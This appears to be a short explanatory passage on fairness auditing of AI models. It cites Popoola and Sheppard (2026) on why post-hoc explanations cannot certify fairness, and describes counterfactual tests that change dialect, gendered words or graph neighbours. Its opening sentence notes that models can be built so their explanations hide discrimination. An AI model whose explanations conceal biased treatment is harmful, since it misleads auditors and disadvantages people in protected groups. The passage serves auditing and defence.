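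Developers can also build a model so that its explanations hide discrimination. This is one reason Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify a model as fair. They add that equal outcomes aren't sufficient evidence of fairness either. Two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group might both get the loan, even though the model penalised one more heavily for debt and rewarded the other more for income.

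An auditor can look for such differences by changing only the signs of group membership in the input, such as dialect or gendered words, and recording changes in both the label and its probability. For a graph classifier, this means also changing the user's neighbours, because they can reveal the user's group even when the user's own posts do not.
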